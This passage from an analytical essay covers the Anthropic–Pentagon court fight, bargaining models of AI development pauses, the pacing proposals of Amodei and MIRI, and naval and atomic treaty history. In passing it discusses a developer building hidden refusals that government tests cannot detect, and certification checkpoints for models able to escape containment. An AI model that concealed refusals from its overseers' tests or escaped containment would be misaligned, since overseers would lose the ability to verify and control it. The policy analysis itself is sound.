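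The two sides continued to meet about other matters. On 17 April Amodei discussed Anthropic's Mythos model with senior White House officials, although part of the Pentagon's blacklisting was still in force. After winning in court in August, the company said it wanted to work "productively with the government", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

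Judge Rita Lin held the Pentagon's willingness to talk against it, reasoning that officials who really feared sabotage by Anthropic would not have been finishing a contract with the company. The government drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that it would have broken off talks if it had wanted to punish Anthropic for speaking out. A party worried that its talks could be used against it might try to negotiate under a without-prejudice clause, though a court could still insist on seeing the record.

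### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon had relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under a military procurement law | A parallel designation under a 2018 supply-chain law |
| Request to suspend the measures | Granted, 26 March | Refused, 8 April |
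| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September |
| What the ruling allows | The Pentagon may choose another supplier but may not impose the wider bans | The Pentagon may remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in work for the department |

Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond first. By then, the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude during a military operation.

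Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the appeals court's two-to-one majority that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary. He had no reason to doubt the company's intentions, but thought the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

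The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Lin's evidence was mainly about models already delivered, which Anthropic can't change, while Katsas was concerned with how the company might build the next one. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, but if those tests can't find a hidden refusal, every supplier poses the same danger, and Anthropic differs mainly in having stated its objections openly.

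On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and by 20 November the court had not decided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample for a prediction.

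### Suspension by a court and by agreement

Lin's order of 26 March suspended the government's measures seventeen days after Anthropic sued. Anthropic conceded nothing to get the order, whereas it had to offer a new classifier in the talks over Fable 5, which took about as long. The order set the baseline as the position just before the announcements of 27 February and restored it. The Pentagon could still do anything it could lawfully have done then, including dropping Claude, so Anthropic regained the right to compete for government work but had no guarantee of getting any.

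A court's suspension can improve the weaker side's bargaining position more than a negotiated suspension can. In the running example, a suspension that A can end at will leaves the split at 65 to 35. A can't end a court's suspension by itself. If both sides think a higher court has an even chance of restoring the measure, their disagreement payoffs average 30 for A and 15 for B, and the split becomes 57.5 to 42.5.

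But a judge can suspend only the measures that the case covers. Lin's order protected Anthropic from one designation, while the other stayed in force because the appeals court was unwilling to interfere with military supplies during a war. The court weighed that interference against what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone. As Wingtech found with the Dutch order, suspending one measure helps little if another is doing the same harm.

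The judges had to decide whether the government had acted lawfully, not what Claude should be allowed to do. After nine months of litigation, the Pentagon and Anthropic still had no agreement on surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Fable 5 negotiations dealt with the flaw that had started that dispute, and neither side had a ruling to appeal.

A government can seldom get a court to suspend another government's measure quickly. The World Trade Organization, where China complained about American chip controls in 2022, cannot suspend a measure while it considers a case.

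## Development pauses: what happens to a lead already gained

No court can order rival states to stop training AI models, so they would have to agree on a pause themselves. If everyone stops at today's level, the country with the best models keeps its advantage for as long as the pause lasts. That country has much less reason to join if the others insist that it give up its advantage first.

Suppose the American lead in AI is worth 20 to the United States and −20 to China. If both keep racing, each also runs a risk of disaster that it counts as a loss of 12. The United States expects to keep nine-tenths of its lead in a race, so it values racing at 18 − 12 = 6. China expects to narrow the lead to a tenth of its current size, so it values racing at −2 − 12 = −14. China would therefore refuse a pause that preserved the full lead, which would leave it with −20. The United States would refuse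 to give up its whole lead before a pause, because it would end up with 0, as would China. But both would accept a pause that left the United States with a smaller lead, worth between 6 and 14.

The range depends on how much the two sides fear the disaster. If each counted it as a loss of 5, Washington would insist on keeping a lead of at least 13 and Beijing would tolerate at most 7, so no pause would suit both. If each counted it as a loss of 20, both would accept either a freeze or full equality. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute with a similar result. In one outcome of its two-player race, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the article, this outcome ends because the laggard grows more afraid of a catastrophe, not because its supply of chips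 is cut.

### Three proposals and their baselines

In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a short letter saying that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that no laboratory thought it could slow down alone. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, points out that the signatories did not want to change the pace yet. They therefore named no baseline date and did not propose freezing or reversing anything. China could support the request without accepting the American lead, but that lead might grow while the tools were being developed.

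On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which their models improve, so that safety work has time to keep up. His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with their governments' help.
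- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The New Indian Express describes four possible levels of coordination with China in the third step of Amodei's plan, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. But Amodei did not propose halting training now, and he did not ask anyone to withdraw a model or switch off chips. He wanted the American controls on chips to stay. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also asked Washington to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres.

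The controls matter to Amodei's plan because the American lead may be shorter than the delay he wants. He hopes to gain a year or two for safety work, but according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026), he would slow down only as far as that lead allows. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If they were right and the gap has not changed much, a year's delay would put the United States about six months behind unless China slowed down too or the gap widened. Chinese developers might slow down somewhat even without an agreement, if they depend on copying American models as much as Amodei thinks.

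Amodei's baseline is a level of ability instead of a date. CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí* describes his idea of checkpoints, where a developer whose model can, for example, escape ordinary containment would have to get it certified before going further. The leader reaches each checkpoint first and has to wait. If certification takes a year and the follower is six months behind, the follower catches up halfway through the wait. Checkpoints can therefore shrink a lead without any gains being reversed, provided they are set above the leader's present level. But Amodei proposed them for companies in democratic countries, and a Chinese company not bound by them could continue without waiting.

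*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by the MIRI researchers, is much stricter. It would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (individual arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also restrict research towards superintelligence. The limits apply to new training, so the baseline is effectively the day the treaty starts to apply. People could keep using current AI that is safe. Owners of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

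The treaty's upper limit on training compute is below what developers have already used. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. A country that had trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP before the treaty could keep using it, while a country without such a model could no longer use that much compute to train one. If training methods improved threefold a year, the low end of the range Barnett cites, the second country would need a little over four years to match that model within the limit. It could take much longer, because the treaty also restricts research on these methods.

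The researchers nevertheless count the loss of the American lead among the treaty's drawbacks. The United States would keep its existing models but lose the chance to move further ahead, and it would share the treaty's governing council with China. If the limit starts when the treaty takes effect, both countries also have a reason to train as much as they can beforehand. An earlier start date, such as the day they announce talks, would remove that incentive but require reliable records of what everyone had trained since.

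| Proposal | Baseline | What it would freeze | What it would reverse, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| Amodei's essay | A level of ability, with no date | Nothing outright, though companies would improve models more slowly | Nothing, and the chip controls stay |
| MIRI's draft treaty | The day the treaty starts to apply | New training above 10²⁴ FLOP and research towards superintelligence | Owners lose the free use of large groups of chips once the treaty applies, but keep current, safe AI |

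In November, Amodei (2026) turned to American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed a legal speed limit on how far AI may take over the work of improving itself. He still wanted Washington to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

### The charge of locking in a lead

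Two days after the September essay, a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about it. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, and that all parties should work together. The state-run Global Times was blunter, calling the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China" in an editorial quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes another line, in which the newspaper accused Amodei of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system".

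Both responses objected to combining a slowdown with measures that would hold back only China, but neither rejected a slowdown itself. China's minister of state security had called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said Beijing would ask what cooperation consists of if the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to chips.

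Critics outside China make the same charge about Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares. A general slowdown would let the company keep its lead. Fudan University in Shanghai had earlier published an analysis of the commercial interests behind Anthropic's policy proposals.

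Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, and that it admitted the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. This is some evidence that he is sincere, but it does not show that the rules he wants would be neutral, because letting evaluators in gives nothing to a competitor. A better reply is that Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, agreed with him and promised to admit evaluators too. But OpenAI is also near the front, and a smaller company would have more to fear from a rule that slowed everyone down.

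Amodei wants to preserve the American lead over China. He says a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger", and that pacing would let companies do safety work without giving up the American lead. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead because whoever leads can shape the rules for everyone. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes extending the American lead to gain time and leverage. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers people who fear that China will catch up by saying that Washington has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

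These arguments give Americans reasons to accept a slowdown but give Beijing none, and some of them would alarm Beijing. They also failed to persuade Trump, who said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

The best argument for protecting the lead is that a leader can stop and check its work only if its rival is far behind. But in the numerical example, Beijing would not accept a pause that left the whole lead in place, and chip controls would make that lead larger. A leader that wants the laggard to pause too therefore has to offer it something in return.

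### Scrapping battleships by agreement

In 1921 the United States was in a similar position with warships. Like Britain and Japan, it was building battleships and battlecruisers, the largest warships of the time, and it could afford to build the most. On 12 November Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that all three countries stop building such ships for ten years and scrap 66 of them, totaling almost 1.9 million tons. He listed the ships country by country, which astonished the admirals in the room.

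The United States would give up 30 ships, 15 of them old and 15 still under construction. It had already spent more than $330 million on the unfinished ships. Britain would scrap 19 old ships and cancel four new ones. Japan would lose ten old ships and seven new ones and cancel plans for eight more. Hughes based the remaining fleets on what he called existing strength, which he translated into a ratio of 5 for the United States, 5 for Britain and 3 for Japan.

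Hughes's proposal froze the American lead over Japan. Its fifteen new ships would have given the United States the strongest fleet in the world within a few years. Hughes gave up that advantage, and Japan kept three-fifths of the American tonnage when it might have fallen much further behind. The sacrifice was smaller than it looked because Congress was reluctant to pay for the ships.

Japan's naval experts wanted a ratio of 7 to 10. They too claimed to measure existing strength, but counted only ships ready for service. The Americans gave partial credit for ships under construction, of which they had more. Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's navy minister, settled for 6 to 10 because he doubted that Japan could win a building race against American industry, and because the navy was already taking about a third of the national budget. In return, the three powers agreed not to build further fortifications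 on many of their Pacific islands, which made it harder for the American fleet to operate near Japan. Unknown to Kato, American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams, so Hughes knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept.

### The *Mutsu*

Hughes's list of ships for Japan to scrap included the battleship *Mutsu*. The Americans classed it as unfinished, but the Japanese delegates insisted that the yard had completed it in October, weeks before the conference opened, and that it was already in service. Schoolchildren had donated money towards it, so scrapping it would have been very unpopular at home. It was also one of the most powerful ships afloat, with 16-inch guns. Under Hughes's plan, Japan and the United States would have had one ship each with guns of that size, and Britain none.

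If Japan kept *Mutsu*, it would have two battleships with 16-inch guns. The negotiators therefore set aside the dispute over whether the ship was "finished" and worked out what the United States and Britain should get in exchange.

| | Keeps or builds | Scraps in exchange | Large warships in total | Ships with 16-inch guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | *Mutsu*, 33,800 tons | *Settsu*, about 21,000 tons | 10, as before | 2 instead of 1 |
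| United States | *Colorado* and *West Virginia*, 65,200 tons together | *Delaware* and *North Dakota*, 40,000 tons together | 18, as before | 3 instead of 1 |
| Britain | Two new ships, up to 70,000 tons together | Four older ships, 91,500 tons together | 20 instead of 22 | 2 instead of 0 |

After these exchanges, the treaty of February 1922 would leave the United States with 525,850 tons, Britain with 558,950 and Japan with 301,320, close to the intended ratio. The compromise spared all parties from admitting they had been wrong about *Mutsu*, but it added five of the most powerful ships to the three fleets combined. Making an exception for Japan therefore meant less disarmament than the parties had sought.

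The Washington Naval Treaty worked because negotiators could trade ships as units. An extra Japanese ship was worth roughly as much as an extra American one, and everyone knew how many there were. The treaty also let countries convert some of the ships they gave up. Japan and the United States each turned two unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers, and both Japanese carriers, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

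### Who gives up the bomb first

The governments that discussed atomic weapons in 1946 could not find such a compromise. Only the United States had the bomb, and it had fewer than a dozen. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

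Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. States would sign a treaty banning the making and use of atomic weapons, and destroy all existing ones within three months of its taking effect. A committee would work on controls separately, and the great powers would keep their vetoes.

| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| What comes first | International control of mines, plants and research | A ban on atomic weapons |
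| When the United States gives up its bombs | After the controls are working | Within three months of the ban taking effect |
| What the Soviet Union risks | It opens its mines and laboratories, and the Americans then decide that the controls are not good enough | Very little |
| What the United States risks | Very little at first | It destroys its bombs while a secret Soviet project continues |

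Each government proposed a sequence of steps that put the main risk on the other. Under Baruch's plan, international officials would have surveyed the Soviet Union's uranium and entered its atomic plants while American bombers could still attack them. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its monopoly before anyone could check for hidden plants in the Soviet Union, a closed country that had already started its own bomb project.

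In 1948 the Soviet Union suggested that both sides act at the same time, with a ban and a system of controls taking effect together. Western governments objected that the proposed inspections were too weak, which a change of timing could not fix. Compromise was also difficult. Hughes could offset one Japanese ship with two American ones, but if the United States had destroyed half its bombs before the controls began, it would still have been the only country with any, and the Soviet Union would still have faced the same danger.

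Washington and Moscow also disagreed about how long the American lead would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb. Stalin had spies inside the project and expected to have one much sooner. The first Soviet test took place in August 1949. Because Moscow expected to eliminate the American lead, a freeze looked unattractive to it. Washington expected most of its lead to survive a race, so it saw little appeal in destroying its bombs first.

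In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied these negotiations for possible lessons about AI. They found that radical plans for control can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". They also concluded that secrecy played an important and perhaps harmful part. A better sequence won't produce an agreement if a government backs control mainly to look peaceful or gain time. It is hard to be confident that Stalin would have stopped his project under any plan, or that the US Senate would have approved giving up the bomb. Some of the failure therefore had nothing to do with the order of steps, but that order gave each government a good reason to refuse, so neither had to show its real intentions.

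### From ships and bombs to models

In 1921, a negotiator could look up the size of a foreign battleship in a published yearbook. In the 1970s, American and Soviet satellites could count each other's missile launchers, which made the SALT agreements possible. The New Indian Express reports that Amodei takes SALT as his model for a speed limit on self-improvement, but objects that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from the outside as one answering users' questions. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because states could not detect them reliably from a distance. The parties to an AI pause might likewise limit only what they could see.

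Negotiators would also need a unit of measurement. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published figures on its models' perplexity in November 2026 and proposed using this as a pacing measure. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower number is better. Negotiators could write such a measure into a treaty, but the figures depend on the text chosen for the test and on how each model divides text into pieces, so companies could not compare themselves fairly without a common test. Perplexity is also a poor measure of what a model learns in later stages of training, when developers teach it to carry out tasks.

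The AI counterpart of *Mutsu* is a model that is still in training when the pause begins. A battleship that is 90 per cent complete can't fight, but a model whose training stops at 90 per cent will usually work nearly as well as the finished one, and the developer can save its weights. So a developer that agrees to stop gives up much less than a navy that scraps a hull, and its rivals would have good reason to ask what happens to the saved copy.

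AI models can also be copied, so a pause may not preserve or remove a lead as intended. A rival could steal the leader's model, or the leader could hide a copy and keep a lead it had promised to give up. Battleships did not pose this problem, because a scrapped ship was gone and Japan could not have stolen an American one.

Developers keep their knowledge after weapons are scrapped or models are deleted. If the United States had destroyed its bombs in 1946, its engineers could have rebuilt them from memory, using existing plants and uranium. Suppose rebuilding took six months, while the Soviet Union needed three years to build its first bomb. If the treaty had then collapsed, the United States would have had a monopoly for two and a half years, so destroying the bombs would have removed only part of its lead. A developer that deletes its best model likewise keeps a head start in training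 the next one.

Chips resemble battleships more than models do. They are physical and countable, and an owner who gives some up can't copy them back. Negotiators who could not agree on the value of a model might therefore agree on a ratio of chips. Suppose the United States had 75 units of computing power and China had 15. If the United States cut its total to 60 and let China grow to 30, the American lead would narrow from 5:1 to 2:1. This is the kind of intermediate lead both governments accepted in the numerical example. Reaching it would require Washington to relax the controls that Amodei wants to keep, or China to make the chips itself.

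An agreed ratio lasts only as long as the weaker party prefers it to a race. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, Japan accepted three-fifths of the American tonnage in capital ships because it could not afford to compete, but many of its officers resented the ratio from the start. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving the treaty, which expired two years later. China's chipmakers are improving, so a ratio that Beijing accepted now might look like a bad deal within a few years. The agreement could set a date for revising the ratio, or let China's share rise on a fixed schedule.
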